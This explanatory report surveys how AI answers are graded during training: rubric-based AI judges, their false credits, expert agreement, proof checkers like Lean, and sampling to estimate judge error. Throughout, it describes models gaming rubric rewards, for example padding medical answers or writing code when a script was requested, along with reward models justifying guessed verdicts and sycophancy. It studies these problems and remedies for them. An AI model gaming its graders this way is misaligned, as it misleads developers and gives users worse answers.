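Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds:

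- The answer meets only part of the criterion (36.0%).
- The answer never states the required point, but the judge infers it (34.6%).
- The answer covers the right topic but not the specific claim (29.4%).

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Human experts may be especially prone to the second kind when they grade derivations, because someone who knows the argument well can fill in a missing step without noticing.

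This study used a panel of AI judges as its reference. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but it could share blind spots with the training judges. The false-credit rates are also conservative, because a credit counted as false only if every judge on the panel rejected it.

### Meeting the criteria and answering worse

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. Panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

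The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should mention but cannot list every way it might mislead. This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not retrain the model with different rubric weights.

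*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on criteria like those it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

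Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length doesn't seem to be the problem, even though the answers were four times as long. When a score is the sum of separate points, an answer can miss the vital decision and make up the lost points with easy extras.

Before any training, the researchers showed this by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so smaller changes in reward mean little.

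| Edit | Change in ordinary rubric reward | Change with grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

The last column shows their remedy, ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. If a group has three equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets two of them earns nothing, whereas scoring each criterion separately would give it two-thirds of the points. A rubric for a derivation could group "states the formula", "justifies it" and "applies it to this case", so that a recalled formula would earn nothing by itself.

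ProRubric raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 under ordinary rubric training to 36.8 without losing coverage, but the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1. Just regrouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss.

### Watching for it during training

The most useful warning sign is a growing gap between the scores of the training judge and those of a held-out judge, whose scores never affect the model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had both judges grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The size of the gap alone isn't informative, since one judge may just be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other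 rose.

The held-out judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so developers can't use it for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

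Reporting accuracy, completeness and length separately also helps, because a single total can hide a drop in accuracy when completeness and length rise.

AI judges are not always a reliable reference, even when they grade without a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared the original science model with the trained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A developer who used only one judge would have been confident in a conclusion that depended on which judge they chose.

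Human experts can settle such cases if they grade enough answers. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% between two points in training. If experts grade 100 answers at each point, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so they could easily miss the fall. With 300 answers at each, the margin is about 7 percentage points. Grading 300 answers at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, which is feasible a few times per training run but not every 20 steps.

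Programs that check answers also need monitoring. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 software fixes that had passed their tests during training. Eighty-seven were wrong, 97 were right and 116 were undecided. At least 29% of all the fixes were therefore wrong, as were 47% of those with a verdict. Newly written tests caught only a quarter of the wrong fixes, mostly because more than half were for tasks that had no new tests.

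### Changing what earns the reward

Developers may be able to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count during training. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They graded all the answers to one prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stayed fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out.

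Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so all three drop out together 50% of the time. This variant further improved the held-out judge's scores.

A more ambitious approach is to update the rubric. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the model's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model seems to have exploited a criterion, an AI judge either rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that cancels the whole reward for any answer that violates it. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", so the model wrote a Python program. The new criterion required a broadcast script.

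With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked near step 100 and then declined. With CARE, it kept rising for all 300 steps and reached 47%. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it didn't. Experts who are short of time might therefore do more good by writing reference answers than by trying to foresee every loophole.

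Developers can also tell the model how strict its evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained models with labels describing the evaluator, then had them answer with a label describing a strict one. The models wrongly agreed with users much less often, but the results varied widely. In six of nine runs, the model learned to respond to the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

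| Remedy | Measure | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | Physicians' criteria, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Dropping about 50% of criteria | Held-out judge, science, Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Rewritten rubrics (CARE) | Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Labels for evaluator strictness | Wrong agreement with the user (lower is better) | 47.9% | 21.6% |

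The rows use different tests, so they don't show which remedy is best. The first three also rely on AI judges and small open models. The dropout score of 57.4 is an average over the last third of training, while the same model peaked at 67.5 under ordinary training. Stopping the ordinary run near that peak would have gained more than dropping criteria did, provided that someone was tracking scores from a held-out judge.

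Experts' written reasons can help train the grader. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studies reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. Such a model can guess the preferred answer and support it with a wrong or trivial criticism, much as a chat model can guess a result and then write a derivation for it. Rewarding the model for critiques that resembled human ones improved its critiques. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a second model on a limited number of them and kept updating it as the reward model changed. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

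## Using AI judges, AI critics and proof checkers with human experts

Experts can grade only a few hundred answers at a time, so developers use software for the rest. An AI judge gives a verdict itself, while an AI critic points out possible faults and leaves the verdict to a person. A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests whether a proof written in a formal language follows the rules of logic.

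An AI judge's verdict is an estimate, and how much trust it deserves depends on how well the judge's past verdicts have matched those of experts. If an AI critic points to a false step and an expert confirms the error, the derivation is unsound, but a critic's failure to find errors is only weak evidence that the derivation is sound. A proof checker can establish that a proof is sound, but none of these tools can show from the proof alone whether a model recalled it.

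### AI judges against experts

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges on 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams. Each judge had the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step. Each matched the expert's mark on at most 38% of the answers. A second expert re-marked 50 of the answers, matching the first expert on 82% and never differing by two marks or more.

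The judges did better on 224 answers to the same problems that language models had written in the style of students.

| Judge | Same mark as expert: students' answers | Same mark: models' answers | Off by two marks or more: models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

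The results for models' answers are the relevant ones for grading chat models. The 82% figure applies only to students' answers, so it isn't clear how far the judges fell short of human agreement on models' answers.

Most AI judges grade university-level proofs too leniently. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade five models' proofs for 272 problems and compared their grades with those of seven AI judges. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts across most subjects, still passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed.

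DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed (about 13% of all proofs) and failed 12.3% of those they passed (about 8% of all proofs), so it misjudged about one proof in five.

The bias also changed direction between subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because these judges marked proofs down for omitting routine steps in standard integrals, which experts allow. Making a judge with this bias stricter in every subject would improve its marks in combinatorics but worsen them in complex analysis.

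In a test relevant to recall, Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges a second rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without a derivation, like Dirichlet's theorem in the earlier example. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the first rubric, so this doesn't prove that the judge failed to apply the new instruction. But the average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs also fell only from 0.957 to 0.926, whereas experts often deducted 0.5 or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip the main argument.

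### When a rubric makes a judge more generous

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and had 14 models mark them from 0 to 7. Giving the models a reference solution and marking scheme improved their agreement with experts on average, but every model still scored below 0.70 on a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily, while two experts scored 0.76. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model scored 0.53.

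Three weaker graders, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, did worse on this measure with the scheme than without it. For example, experts gave one faulty proof 0 out of 7. Without the scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave it 0.69 on average and objected to how the proof set up its central graph. With the scheme, Kimi called the same graph "a viable reformulation" and gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts. Ospanov and colleagues chose their examples for the size of the gap, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

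This probably happens because a marking scheme lists the parts of a correct proof, and a weak grader awards marks for the right words in each part without noticing that the later parts depend on a false start. A model that recalled the outline of a standard proof and misapplied it would write a proof like this, with the right words built on a false start.

Asking the same judge again doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Gemini 3 Pro's majority verdict over 16 attempts was 1.38 marks too generous on average. Ospanov and colleagues reduced this error to 0.34 by having the model argue for every mark from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments. Repetition helps more when a judge's marks vary between attempts. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), averaging five attempts by a small model raised its correlation with human marks on 90 proofs from 0.56 to 0.73. Combining this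 model with two different judges raised the correlation above 0.8.

### Newer judges

AI judges do fairly well when they have a reference solution and only need to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared several with experts on 200 olympiad proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which cost about a hundredth as much as Opus, on 87.5%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a better guide. The kappa values were between about 0.65 and 0.72. The differences between these judges are too small to rank them.

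A team can also choose which mistakes its AI judges make more often by changing how many votes a proof needs to pass. Grayzel ran three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. When two votes were enough, the judges passed 91.2% of the good proofs, but experts had failed about a quarter of the proofs that passed. Requiring all three votes cut that share to about one in seven, but the judges then passed only 77.7% of the good proofs. The stricter rule seems better for choosing training examples, where missing a good proof usually does less harm than including a bad one.

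Research proofs without a reference solution are harder to check, even for the latest models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. The checking tool OSVerify, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. OSVerify also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints in a set. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. These cases don't give an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat twelve clean reports as twelve independent opinions.

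### What AI critics find

Researchers can test a critic by planting errors in a text and counting how many it finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed had been made by deleting information from a paper. This weakness is worrying for grading derivations, where the fault is often a missing step. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a critic that objected to nearly everything could also have scored well.

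AI critics are also poor at checking references. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors.

### Do people grade better with help?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

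In experiments at Google DeepMind, paid raters who were not subject experts judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. Raters who saw the checker's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. When the checker's own verdict was wrong, raters who saw its evidence still did no worse than unaided raters.

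Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit. Raters then reached 86% accuracy when the checker was right, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In a later round, after practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the checker's full output made raters less accurate.

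*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance. People who saw a model's two best answers did better on questions the model had answered correctly, but not on those it had answered incorrectly. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that gave citations made reviewers of court cases faster and more accurate.

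An expert who checks an AI's verdict can also miss its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings nearly as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). At these rates, if 20 of 100 AI verdicts were wrong, experts would catch about nine of them and wrongly object to eight correct ones. Asking an expert to approve a verdict is a weak check, and it's safer to have the expert grade the answer before seeing the AI's verdict.

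### Debate

In AI debate, which researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more helpful than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19.

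The starting accuracy was low because, by design, about half the judges held a mistaken belief about the topic. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, since the percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these experiments involved experts grading derivations, but they still give graders who ask an AI to defend a derivation a reason to ask for the best case against it too.

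### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. The author first states the theorem with every term defined. The earlier proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction, so in Lean it would have a starting case and a step from n to n + 1.

Lean specifies exactly what each part of a proof by induction must prove. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each part proves it and that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem the kernel has already checked. If the author proved the second part only for even n, Lean would reject the proof. The kernel does not accept "clearly" as a reason. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

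A proof checker settles soundness only for the theorem as written, so someone has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Suppose an author writes the sum of the first n odd numbers as the sum of 2i − 1 but mistakenly starts at i = 0 instead of i = 1. In ordinary arithmetic, the extra term is −1 and the sum is n² − 1. In Lean, the extra term is 0, so Lean would accept a proof that the sum equals n².

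The Lean proof may also differ from the English proof that a grader reads. If a model leaves a step out of its English proof and fills the gap when translating it into Lean, Lean will accept the translation, but the English proof is still incomplete. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites a paper on this problem called *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. A developer who trains a model on the English text still needs someone to grade that text.

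### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

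In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. Nobody had to check the proof by hand, but people still had to make sure that the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof, was the Riemann hypothesis.

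These checks establish that the proof is sound, but not where its ideas came from. We know that Claude did not recite the whole proof only because nobody had published one in 167 years, and it could still have recalled many of the techniques. We depend on Alpöge's account for the division of credit. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of refereeing and proof checking, notes that Alpöge credited Claude with one specific ingredient.

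The same history lists another of Claude's Lean proofs, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days in September 2026 and ran to more than 13 million lines. Mathematicians have had a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so Claude could have recalled its central ideas. The kernel checks both proofs by the same rules, whether or not their ideas were recalled.

Lean is also no help with a medical recommendation or a legal argument, except for any mathematics inside it.

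### Dividing the work

A grading team can automate any check with a definite answer and give experts the work that needs judgement.

| Task | Software | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers and code | Checks all of them | Confirm the reference answers and tests |
| Formal proofs | Lean checks every step | Confirm the statement and read the prose version |
| Written derivations | At least two different AI judges grade all of them | Write reference solutions and criteria, settle disagreements and grade a random sample |
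| Possible faults | A critic lists them with the relevant passages | Give their own verdict first, then check the list |
| Recall | Runs altered questions and searches for matching text | Design the alterations and identify borrowed arguments |

Grading criteria should be yes-or-no questions where possible. *SoK* (2026), a survey of grading for legal answers, found that AI judges agree best with experts on such criteria.

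Experts need to sample the answers that the software accepts as well as those it rejects. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge sort Claude Opus 4.6's proofs of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, over three runs. Two experts reviewed every proof that the judge marked wrong, plus a sample of those it classified as taking a different route from the standard proof. Their review changed the total number of errors only from 29 to 26. But the judge had put more than two-thirds of the proofs in categories that the experts did not sample, so they could not find errors it had missed there.

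Checking answers that graders disagree about is a way to find grading mistakes with little effort. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a strict answer-checking program graded 997 answers and disagreed about 128. An author judged a sample of these without knowing either verdict, which led to an estimate that GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted about 4% of all the answers. This method can't find mistakes that both graders make, so it should only supplement a random sample.

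### Estimating the judge's error rate

Suppose an AI judge has passed 8,000 derivations and failed 2,000. The team randomly selects 300 passes and 200 fails, mixes them, and has an expert grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. A second expert settles any case where the first disagrees with the judge.

| Judge's verdict | Total | Sampled | Judge wrong in sample | Estimated mistakes in total |
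|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 800 |
| Fail | 2,000 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 500 |

The estimated error rate is (800 + 500) / 10,000, or 13%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Dividing the 80 mistakes by the 500 sampled derivations would give 16%, which is too high because fails are overrepresented in the sample.

For training, the share of unsound derivations that the judge passes matters more than the reliability of its passes. The judge wrongly passed about 800 unsound derivations and correctly failed about 1,500. It therefore missed 35% of them (800 / 2,300), with a margin of about 8 points, even though 90% of its passes were correct.

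The second expert keeps the first expert's mistakes from being counted as the judge's errors. The agreement between human judges in the Open Proof Corpus suggested that experts are wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, a lone expert would wrongly reject about 14 of the 270 sound passes, and the estimated share of bad passes would rise from 10% to about 14%.

At 15 minutes per derivation, the first readings take 125 hours and the 80 or so second readings take about 20 more, compared with 2,500 hours to grade everything once. The team should sample each subject separately if it can, because a judge that is too lenient in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis may look accurate on average. It also needs a fresh sample as training proceeds, because the old error rate will be out of date if the model learns to exploit the judge.
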